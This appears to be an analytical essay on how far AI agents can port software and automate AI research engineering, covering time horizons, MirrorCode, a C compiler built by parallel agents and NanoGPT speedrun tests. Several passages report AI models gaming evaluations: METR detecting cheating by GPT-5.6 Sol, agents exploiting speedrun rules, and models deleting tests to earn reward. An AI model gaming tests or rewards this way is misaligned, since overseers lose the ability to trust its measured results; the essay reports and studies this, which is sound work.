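To test a full training system convincingly, engineers would train the same model with the old and new software, using the same starting weights and data. The two loss curves could not match exactly, so engineers would first repeat the old run with different random seeds to see how much its curve varied. The new curve should stay within that range. The new software should also process about as many tokens per second on the same number of chips, and both runs should be long enough to expose faults like SmolLM3's. None of the ports above came with such a comparison.

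This kind of test is expensive even with a perfect reference system, because it needs several long training runs. Engineers can save money by comparing shorter runs of smaller models, but those tests are the most likely to miss a fault that appears late or only at scale. Bun's agents could rerun their tests after every change, while agents porting a training system could afford only a few full-scale tests and would have to choose their experiments carefully.

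The lack of a public example is only weak evidence that agents can't do this. Brown's story became public because AMD wanted to sell chips, but a company that had used agents to port its training system would have little reason to publish the loss curves and speeds, which could help its competitors.

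## How long a task does a finished port represent?

Developers often describe a port by the human work it replaced. Sumner thought the Bun port would have taken three engineers about a year, and Toub thought GitHub's would have taken a whole team a year or two. Forecasters use a similar unit, the time horizon, which measures the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. In November 2026, the best models had a time horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks. Three engineer-years is about 6,000 hours, so if the Bun port counts as a single task, agents can do tasks about 150 times longer than METR's measurements suggest. Part of this gap comes from measuring different things, but part of it is real, because agents can do much longer tasks when they can check their own work.

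### From timed tasks to a horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), METR estimates an agent's time horizon by fitting a logistic curve to its results on tasks that people have also done. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded, so if three people needed 1, 2 and 4 hours, it counts as a 2-hour task. The agent attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure, so tasks with a graded score need a pass mark, which METR sets at human level.

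Solving the curve's formula for the human time *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b).

Here *h* is again the 50% horizon and *b* the steepness of the curve. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies that *b* is about 0.6. Its 90% horizon would then be

12 hours × (1/9)^(1/0.6) ≈ 18 minutes.

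The same model's time horizon can range from a coffee break to a long working day, depending on how often the model has to succeed. METR doesn't publish horizons at very high success rates because it would need many more short tasks to measure them accurately.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists recent estimates from METR's data file:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
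|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The intervals are wide because only 5 of the 228 tasks in that suite take people 16 hours or more. METR added much longer tasks for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles every 3.6 months.

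Cheating has also made the horizon harder to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. According to R&D World, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates reliable.

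Hours would not be a uniform unit of difficulty even if they were measured perfectly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Ratios of horizons, such as the "150 times" above, are only a rough guide to how much more capable an agent is.

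### Why a year of work in 11 days is not a one-year horizon

A time horizon summarizes an agent's successes and failures across many tasks, while the Bun port is a single task that became famous because it succeeded. Extending Opus 4.6's curve far beyond METR's tasks gives it about a 4% chance on a task that takes a person a year, or 2,000 hours. If 20 teams each tried one such task, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one would succeed, and the public would probably hear only about the successes. A single year-long success is therefore compatible with a 12-hour horizon. This doesn't show that Bun was lucky, since Sumner used a stronger model on a well-tested program.

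The human time is also a guess, because nobody ported Bun by hand, and estimates vary widely. Sumner estimates three engineer-years. At the $165,000 salary that Gergely uses, Anthropic's figure of $3 to $4 million per million lines implies 10 to 13 engineer-years if applied to the Zig code, or 18 to 24 if applied to the million lines of Rust. Guesses about long tasks are unreliable in general. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, AI models' estimates of the human time for the same task sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The author's estimates were three to eight times lower than the models', partly because a person with weeks to spend can find clever shortcuts.

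The estimate also depends on who would do the work. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues in METR's code. METR times people who are new to the code, while Sumner was thinking of engineers who knew Bun well, so by METR's standard the Bun port might count as more than three years. The difference would probably be much smaller than 5 to 18 times, though, because newcomers would have to learn the codebase only once in a year of work.

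The biggest problem is that a port splits into small pieces. METR wants each task to be a coherent unit that is hard to divide, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, so Sumner's 6,000 hours average about four hours per file, which is well within the horizon of recent models. The port was closer to 1,448 separate tasks than to one 6,000-hour task, although the files did depend on one another.

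In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra argues that most long projects can be divided into smaller pieces. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of a single failing test, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and people almost always split a project of several years into milestones. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR therefore suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. Suppose a port needs two weeks of planning, then 1,000 independent half-day translations, then four weeks of integration. One person would need about two years, but a large enough team could finish in just over six weeks. Six weeks is a better estimate of how long an agent has to stay on course.

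Splitting up a project takes skill too. Cotra guesses that dividing a six-month project into pieces that people could complete without knowing anything about the whole might itself take two months. Unlike a new project, a port like Bun's starts with files and functions that show where to divide the job, so most of this work is already done.

Finally, Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their workflows, while METR's agents work alone. If an agent would have gone wrong after two days without an engineer's correction, the engineer has split one long task into two shorter ones. A five-minute correction may determine whether the task succeeds, so comparing hours of human and agent work understates its importance.

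The port is still just as useful. Cotra suggests that if agents can reliably complete 80-hour tasks and divide up the work, they might make steady progress on projects of any size without ever reaching a one-year time horizon. She doubts that this will fully work, because teams benefit when everyone understands the whole project in ways that no written plan captures.

### Why agents can go further when they can check their work

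Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in April 2026, estimated that public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on tasks that are easy to check, given a good scaffold and a budget similar to the cost of hiring a person for the same work. He thought this horizon was about 20 times as long as the one on METR's tasks, and that a ratio of well over 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a ratio of about four. Multiplying Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks by 20 gives 240 hours, or about six working weeks, which is near the bottom of his range.

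He bases the estimate on demonstrations, some of them his own, rather than a fitted curve. Like published ports, demonstrations can be selected for success, although he saw agents fail as well as succeed in his own trials.

His explanation is that agents can test their work and recover from bad decisions, and a simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Without any checks, it finishes with no mistakes only

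0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

of the time, or about once in 23,000 attempts. Now suppose that tests catch 99% of the mistakes and the agent fixes every mistake they catch. An uncorrected mistake then occurs only once in 10,000 steps, and the chance of a correct result rises to

0.9999^1000 ≈ 90%.

The agent is no better at any individual step. If the tests catch only 90% of mistakes, the chance falls to 37%, so the horizon on this kind of work depends heavily on test quality. The Messages API port shows how easily a team can overestimate it.

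This mechanism also explains why Greenblatt expects horizons to grow faster and faster. An agent that notices and fixes all its mistakes could work on a task of any length, so beyond some point each doubling of the horizon becomes easier than the last. He thinks agents have already reached that point on tasks that are easy to check.

Greenblatt thinks the horizon is far shorter at 90% reliability. He attributes most of an agent's failures to differences between tasks, since some contain a part the agent can't do however often it tries. Retrying helps with random mistakes, but not when the agent lacks a necessary idea or can't see that its result is wrong. If one task in five contains such an obstacle, the agent can't reach 90% at any task length. Software with many processes running at once is a likely example, because Greenblatt finds it much harder to build by small improvements.

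He also expects agents to do much better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks that only an outside evaluator can check. The PyTorch-to-JAX conversions studied by Song and colleagues, which had a hidden evaluator, support this. The tasks averaged 4.4 hours. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 gives about a 65% chance of success at that length, but the newer Opus 4.7 passed only 29% of them. These were also exacting numerical tasks, so the hidden evaluator may explain only part of the difference.

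### Rebuilding programs without their source code

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with METR, avoids two of the weaknesses of published ports because the programs are chosen in advance and the agents work without supervision. The agents must rebuild 25 command-line programs, including data tools, interpreters and cryptography software.

The agent gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program on any input to see the output, but it never sees the source code. It therefore has to design the program's structure itself, whereas in a port the old code supplies one. As Epoch AI explains, a solution passes only if its output exactly matches the original's on every test, and about a third of the tests are hidden from the agent. The agents have no internet access, and scoring runs on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program. When Epoch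 AI instructed agents to cheat, none succeeded.

Claude Opus 4.7 led in June 2026 with a solve rate of 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes an estimate from the benchmark's paper that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The best run by any model was perfect on 17 of the 25 programs and above 99% on four more. The agents did worst on ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

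The best-known result is the rebuild of gotree, a toolkit for evolutionary trees with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251, or between $0.37 and $3.14 per hour of human work, assuming 40-hour weeks. The best versions technically failed the benchmark because they passed only 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The failed test covered a rarely used command for date annotations, which is a good reason to report near misses as well as perfect scores. Opus 4.7 also rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple with about 61,000 lines of code. One of the largest tasks ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

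The programs are open source, so the models had probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the agents succeeded, although Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped. Remembering the original code matters less in a port like Bun's, where the agents have that code anyway. A model would gain an unfair advantage there mainly by remembering a finished version in the new language.

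A reader of *The Epoch Brief* objected that most of the programs in MirrorCode are collections of standard functions, each small enough for a model to write easily. The same objection applies to Bun's 1,448 files, and it probably explains much of the success on gotree, which has many separate commands. But the agents in MirrorCode still had to work out for themselves what the functions were and make them fit together. The benchmark is therefore better evidence than a supervised port that agents can organise a large project when they have an exact answer to check against.

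Nobody timed people on these programs, so the 56% can't be converted into a proper time horizon. Estimates for gotree alone range from 2 to 17 weeks, more than an eightfold difference.

### Splitting a compiler among 16 agents

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch in Rust. A simple loop gave each agent a new session whenever it finished one. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

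The agents chose their own tasks and worked in parallel while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. They got stuck on Linux because compiling it was effectively one task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. His new test program compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was probably in one of the files Claude's compiler had compiled, and the agents could narrow it down by compiling more of those files with GCC. Different agents could then look for different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, so the agents also had to search for those pairs.

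This is the clearest example of how a person can shorten the task an agent faces. The compiler was just as large after Carlini's change, but the agents no longer had to work on it as a whole. He spent most of his effort on the tests and surrounding software, and warned that agents would solve the wrong problem unless the checks were nearly perfect.

The compiler also had serious limitations. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and its own assembler and linker, which produce the final program, were still unreliable. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC compiles with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke old ones, and Carlini could not get Opus 4.6 much further despite trying hard. Estimating the length of the task from how long people take to write a finished compiler would therefore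 overstate what the agents did.

Carlini calls it a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. They couldn't look up an existing compiler, but they could still have remembered one from training, since C compilers are common in textbooks and open-source code. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner concluded that AI is automating implementation, including rewrites and translation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

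### Greenblatt's forecast for the end of 2026

In April, Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on easy-to-check tasks would be years to decades, while the 90% horizon would be more like hours or days. By early December, the evidence made a 50% horizon of years plausible but did not establish it.

If the gap is still 20-fold, METR's November estimate of about 40 hours implies a horizon of 800 hours, or roughly five working months. A one-year horizon would require a 50-fold gap, and a ten-year horizon would require a 500-fold gap. Greenblatt expected the gap to grow, and agents have improved quickly at rebuilding software since he wrote. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 13, 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 fully rebuilt nine programs on another benchmark, ProgramBench, more than four times the previous best. They included the database SQLite and the video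 toolkit FFmpeg, both developed over more than two decades.

Those decades of development don't measure the length of the porting task, since copying a finished program is much faster than inventing it. The Bun and GitHub ports are better examples of work that would have taken people years, but people supervised both, and neither came from a random sample. Testing the forecast would require choosing checkable, year-long tasks in advance, giving agents a human-sized budget for each, and counting the failures. For the forecast to hold, at least half of the attempts would have to succeed.

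Greenblatt's prediction of a much shorter horizon at 90% reliability has more support. The best model on MirrorCode in June failed 44% of the time, even though the benchmark included small programs and gave agents an exact reference to test against. Newer models probably fail less often, but an engineer who wants nine in ten ports to succeed still can't use the lengths of the most famous ports as a guide.

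## How much of AI research engineering resembles a migration?

Some of the software that AI researchers need is almost as easy to specify and check as a port, but much of their other work isn't, and agents make far less progress on it. A port comes with an old program to copy, usually has tests, and divides naturally into files. Agents that rely on these conditions will be less useful to a research engineer who can't supply them.

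### A port and five research-engineering tasks

| Task | Clear specification | Reference system | Cheap checking | Divisible | Needs new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porting a program to another language | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Few |
| Building an internal tool | Usually | Sometimes | Usually | Yes | Few |
| Implementing a specified architecture | Yes | Engineers can write one | At small scale | Partly | Few |
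| Building a training environment | Partly | No | No | Yes | Some |
| Speeding up a large training run | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Some |
| Choosing the next experiment | No | No | Rarely | Hardly | Many |

The ratings are rough judgements about typical cases. They mostly follow the way Greenblatt sorts AI research work in his Redwood Research post.

An internal tool might collect the loss curves from hundreds of experiments and plot them together. Engineers can say exactly what it should do, and they notice quickly if it fails. Greenblatt counts well-specified tools like this as easy to check.

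He also includes fast implementations of an architecture that someone has already specified precisely. There may be no old program to copy, but an agent can write a slow, obvious version and use that as the reference system. Suppose a new architecture needs, at each position in a text, the average of all the numbers so far:

```python
# Obvious: adds everything up again at each position
def slow(x):
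    return [sum(x[:i + 1]) / (i + 1) for i in range(len(x))]

# Fast: keeps a running total
def fast(x):
    return np.cumsum(x) / np.arange(1, len(x) + 1)
```

For 1,000 numbers, the slow version does about 500,000 additions and the fast one about 1,000. Checking the fast version's results against the slow version's makes the job close to a port, but only at sizes the slow version can handle. If the fast version keeps its total in half precision, a 16-bit number format, a running total of ones stops at 2,048 because the format can't represent 2,049. A test on 1,000 ones would pass, but the average of 4,096 ones would come out as 0.5.

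A training environment gives a model tasks and rewards its successful attempts. For example, an environment for fixing bugs might reward the model whenever the tests pass. If the model can also earn the reward by deleting the tests, the environment runs without errors but teaches the model to cheat. Engineers may discover this only by reading many attempts or training a model. Greenblatt is unsure how to classify the work of building environments, partly because nobody knows how much harm results if a fair share of them are flawed.

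Speeding up a large training run has a clear aim and a reference system, the existing run. But checking a change at full scale is expensive, and some changes deliberately alter what the software does. For example, engineers can let processors continue without waiting for the newest version of the model's weights. This saves time, but each update then uses slightly outdated weights, and engineers have to train the model further to find out how much this harms it.

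Choosing the next experiment is the part of AI research engineering that least resembles a migration. When SmolLM3 fell behind its predecessor, the engineers had to suspect tensor parallelism without a document that listed it as a possible cause. Greenblatt makes an exception for experiments with prompts and scaffolds, where a good benchmark that is cheap to run can show within minutes whether an idea worked.

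He concludes that not much of today's AI research is both easy to check and possible without many new ideas, and that infrastructure and efficiency work come closest. He isn't confident about this, because companies may find ways to reorganise their research so that more of it suits agents. Nobody has published how many hours research engineers spend on each kind of task. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. But the list comes from a literature review and brainstorming, and counting tasks would give a rare, minor task the same weight as a difficult daily one.

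### Results from inside OpenAI

OpenAI's figures on its own work suggest that "engineering" is too broad a category for predicting what agents can do. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models for users. Inference coding is engineering, yet agents did worse on it than on the research tasks. This may be because inference code has to be fast as well as correct. Speed is also where the evidence on hardware ports was weakest.

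According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a minimal share of the work researchers delegated. Researchers probably delegate tasks they expect agents to be able to do, so these success rates are likely higher than agents would achieve on a random sample of research work.

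### Greenblatt's test of one scaffold

Greenblatt compared the two kinds of work more directly by running the same scaffold on both. He gave it two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work, and one hard AI research task. Before the software projects, he spent an hour or two writing guidance on goals, measures of success and infrastructure, and he reused much of it for other tasks.

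The agents did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work on the software projects. One result beat or nearly beat a large closed-source program in some respects but fell short in others, and it had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. On the AI research task, the agents made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. Even if we compare the low end of the software range with the high end of the research range, the agents did about ten times as much work on the software projects.

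The research task was also easy to check, so ease of checking alone can't explain the difference. The agents had to improve something that people had already optimised well. They were poor at finding good ideas, choosing between them and deciding how long to spend on each. They mostly made small adjustments, wasted computing power and spent a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish.

The AI agents made poor decisions in both the research task and the software projects. In the software projects, they chose the wrong priorities, stopped before attempting serious improvements and needed reminders to clean up their code. But there was always another missing feature to add or failing test to fix, so a bad decision wasted time without ruining the project. In the research task, almost all the easy improvements were gone, so more effort in a poor direction achieved little.

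This evidence is only suggestive. Greenblatt doesn't name the tasks, so nobody can repeat the test or judge how representative they were. He also graded the results and estimated the human working time himself, and only one task was AI research. Changing the prompts and scaffold settings made little difference to his results, so a badly chosen prompt probably doesn't explain them. But he ran the tests in early 2026, and several generations of stronger models have come out since.

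Greenblatt's attempts to automate AI safety research fall between these results. The agents completed relatively straightforward work that would take a person a day to a few weeks. The agents' poor judgment was the main obstacle, and he often worked around it by having them do the project far more thoroughly than a person would, including work of little value. That works when the extra work uses few resources, but it would be wasteful if each experiment needed thousands of GPUs.

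### Are ports just easy to delegate?

Another explanation for the gap is that ports are easy to share among many workers who know little about the whole program. Someone new to a port with a good test suite can work in four steps:

1. Pick a failing test.
2. Use the old program to find out what should happen.
3. Write the missing behaviour.
4. Run the other tests to make sure that nothing else broke.

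A newcomer might be able to make progress this way in only a few days, then hand the work to someone else. As with Cotra's example of a port shared among a large team, the agent's true horizon may then be much shorter than the time the whole port takes, perhaps a few days or a week.

This explanation fits the way ports fail. A huge team of newcomers would make many mistakes in behaviour the tests didn't cover and would write code that was hard to maintain, and agents have done both. The explanation also implies that agents' success on ports won't carry over to work that is hard to delegate, even when that work is easy to check.

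Greenblatt broadly agrees, and accepts that the horizon may be only a few days when measured this way. He adds that his estimates limit an agent's budget to between 1% and 100% of what people would cost. More importantly, he thinks even a short horizon of this kind could have large effects. He imagines a team that replaces each member after a week and can use up to about 100 times the labour a task would normally need. An AI with an even chance of matching that team might speed up AI research considerably, and would matter much more than one with a conventional time horizon of one week.

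He also points out that agents can absorb a project's written notes much faster than people can, so they lose less at each handover.

Ports can still be relevant to research engineering, but the delegation argument means forecasters should ask which parts of the work newcomers could do in short stints. Building training environments looks like one such part, because engineers can usually build and check each environment separately. A training recipe is harder to divide because its parts interact. For example, a learning rate that works well with one optimiser, the algorithm that updates a model's weights, may work badly with another.

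### What a 1% improvement costs

The best public test of agents on a well-optimised training program uses the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use eight H100 GPUs to train the model to a fixed loss on held-out text. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2.

In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to introduce the expenditure horizon, the budget at which human work on a problem begins to yield more than an agent's work for the same money. Agents tend to find some improvements quickly and then slow down, while people progress more steadily. If *A(x)* is the percentage improvement an agent finds with *x* dollars, and people need *c* dollars for each 1%, the horizon is the budget at which

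A(x) = x/c.

To estimate *c*, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. These records took about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, which is about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model's estimates of the effort behind every record were roughly similar after METR corrected them against the interviews. METR settled on 16 hours at $150 an hour and rounded the result to $2,500.

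That figure is probably too low, because one contestant also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, which is more than the 24-hour average for the six records in the interviews.

METR then ran six agents, each with a different model, on the version of the program from March 2026, which trained in about 86 seconds. Each agent could use 32 GPUs and spend up to $10,000 over five days. Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost in most runs. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran the agents' solutions many times to confirm the improvements.

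The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in these reruns, so their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5%, which would have cost about $3,750 in human labour. At the same rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a 4% improvement.

The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two best agents' ideas were good enough to accept, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was an overhaul of the data loader, which GPT-5.5 found by measuring how long each training step took. An agent might also do this kind of engineering in a port. But GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small adjustments to a few settings. Some changes exploited the competition's rules, for example by freezing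 part of the model just before it reached the target loss.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the assumption tenfold changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. The 1.5% improvement doesn't depend on that assumption, and it is small for a program that people had made about 30 times faster.

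Running more agents helps with a port because every file needs translating, so the work can be divided among them. It helps much less with optimisation if the agents all think of the same improvements. Even if one agent finds a 1% improvement for less than a person would charge, 20 agents won't necessarily find 20%. METR compares the problem to picking apples. The first agent quickly picks the apples on the lower branches, leaving none for a second agent of the same height.

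METR's runs were probably inefficient, and they don't measure what people and agents could achieve together. The program already included some improvements made with AI, which left less for the agents to find. The Decoder points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the results may understate what newer agents can do.

### Multi-day runs with 18 models

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, did test those newer models. The AI company ran 153 attempts with 18 models on another version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, and the longest runs lasted more than eight days. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best human result, still awaiting confirmation, was 2,600 steps.

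| Model | Steps after one day | Best result | Share of the gap closed | Days run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

The exact ranking is unreliable because two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, while Fable 5 and Opus 5 were only 35 steps apart. Prime Intellect also usually continued only the best of three or more runs, so these are the models' best results rather than typical ones. But Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were 224 steps apart after a day, which is too large a difference to be noise.

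According to Prime Intellect, nearly all the models proposed similar improvements, and the stronger ones ran better experiments. Weak models often rejected an idea after one unlucky run or because of a bug in their own code. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because it had scaled the numbers wrongly. Strong models repeated borderline experiments, removed changes that had stopped helping, and retested old failures after changing the recipe. One late retest saved 31 steps. When Fable 5 could find no more single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

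This is evidence that optimisation is harder to delegate than a port. A newcomer told to test one change at a time would have discarded two changes that were useful together, and a note that a change had failed would have misled the next worker once the recipe changed. Fable 5 succeeded partly because it kept track of what each result meant.

The agents closed much more of the gap here than METR's results would suggest, but they had an easier starting point because people had already found improvements worth hundreds of steps, and the agents knew that a better method existed. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this is a real limit or a result of the competition's format. It also mentions another test, NanoGPT-Bench, where agents given about 2.7 days recovered less than 10% of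 five months of human progress.

### Does progress come from research taste or ordinary engineering?

Greenblatt argues in the same Redwood Research post that a lot of AI progress comes from relatively uninteresting research. Agents that mainly recombine known techniques could therefore matter, and very fast engineers with mediocre research taste (the judgment to choose good problems and experiments) could be extremely valuable. He thinks agents could resemble such engineers after moderate improvements in taste, with people still supplying ideas.

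The history of the speedrun offers some support. In April 2026, METR classified the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster. Shallow and moderately difficult changes accounted for a factor of 21, and deeper ideas for only about 1.5. By origin, techniques imported from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations 3.0, and ideas invented during the speedrun 1.6. One record made training 30% faster by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool. This switch was essentially a migration, and the hard work was building the tool.

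But the classification makes research look more ordinary than it was, because it includes only changes that worked. One contestant spent about 20 of the 25 hours behind a record exploring ideas, most of which failed. Such a change can look shallow afterwards, even though finding it took judgment. The speedrun also imported techniques from other people's research, so its contestants didn't have to discover them. Deep ideas can also be more valuable outside the speedrun. Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun, later helped to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, while many small adjustments probably work only for NanoGPT.

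Easy improvements also became scarcer. Each 1% improvement cost about $200 in human labour early on and about $2,500 later. New inventions accounted for one of the first 20 records and a third of the later ones. METR's agents started after most of the easy changes had been made, and found little. Ordinary engineering may therefore produce most of the progress just after a new tool, chip or architecture arrives, and a much smaller share once people have optimised the result.

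Tests on two complete research projects also suggest that engineering is not enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They misjudged what was worth publishing, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their designs and failed to back out of dead ends. The original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Two projects are a small sample, but they separate engineering from research unusually clearly.

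*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the other test, in which agents had to find a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved at most 15% of the published method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. The test covers only one method, and matching a published success is a high standard that most human researchers would probably also miss in the same few days.

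Failures like these can also hide steady improvement. In one experiment, 12 models released over three years tried to reproduce a published study in which two programs debate what digit an image shows. Nearly every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded as simply right or wrong, but grading against a list of 14 requirements showed that the models had been improving since GPT-3.5. A single missing minus sign caused some of the later failures by making the two programs cooperate instead of compete. The comparison is limited because the requirements came from a published study, and for a new research question nobody knows in advance what a correct answer would contain.

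*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that research taste is improving fast. The benchmark has eight unpublished AI research tasks. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, does the programming, so coding skill doesn't affect the score. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used their best attempt at each task as the baseline.

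To reach the same score, the experts needed about 2.3 times as much computing for their experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 did (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so the model was probably better than the experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much. In April, Greenblatt thought that AI was at least several years away from matching top experts at using expensive resources, at the current rate of progress. TasteVal suggests that this estimate was too long for at least some research problems.

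Sherburn finds that the best models' advantage in computing has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the final scores are still doubling about every 14.6 months. Forecasters should be cautious about extrapolating the faster trend, because two ways of measuring the same runs give such different rates.

TasteVal also gives the model a fixed problem and a score to improve. The agents in the two research-project tests had to decide what a worthwhile result would look like or invent a method themselves. A model can therefore be better than experts at choosing the next experiment on a defined problem and still be poor at choosing the problem. In *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), AI researchers predicted that engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas. That distinction now needs revising, because choosing and interpreting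 experiments can also be automated when the goal is clear enough.

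## How much would cheap migrations speed up AI research?

Agents that can't do most of a research engineer's job could still speed up AI research by making code easier to port. The direct speedup is probably only a few per cent, because researchers would still have to do the rest of their work. Easier porting could also help indirectly, for example by letting companies run experiments on chips they couldn't use before. Together, these effects probably explain only a small part of the recent speedup at Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

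### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week on ports, and agents make ports 20 times faster. The four hours shrink to 12 minutes, but the other 36 hours don't change, so the same work now takes 36.2 hours. The researcher has become 40 ÷ 36.2 ≈ 1.10 times as fast.

In general, if a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster, work that used to take one unit of time takes 1 − *s* for the unchanged part and *s*/*k* for the rest. Total speed therefore rises by a factor of

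1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of time spent on ports | Ports 6 times faster | Ports 20 times faster | Ports take no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.71 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

The shares are illustrative, because nobody has published how much time AI researchers spend on ports. Most of the people METR's Thomas Kwa asked found it reasonable to assume that researchers spent about half their time on all coding before AI, so 50% for ports alone is almost certainly too high. If ports took a tenth of coding time, their share would be 5%. It could be much higher for a few months at a company moving its training software to a new chip.

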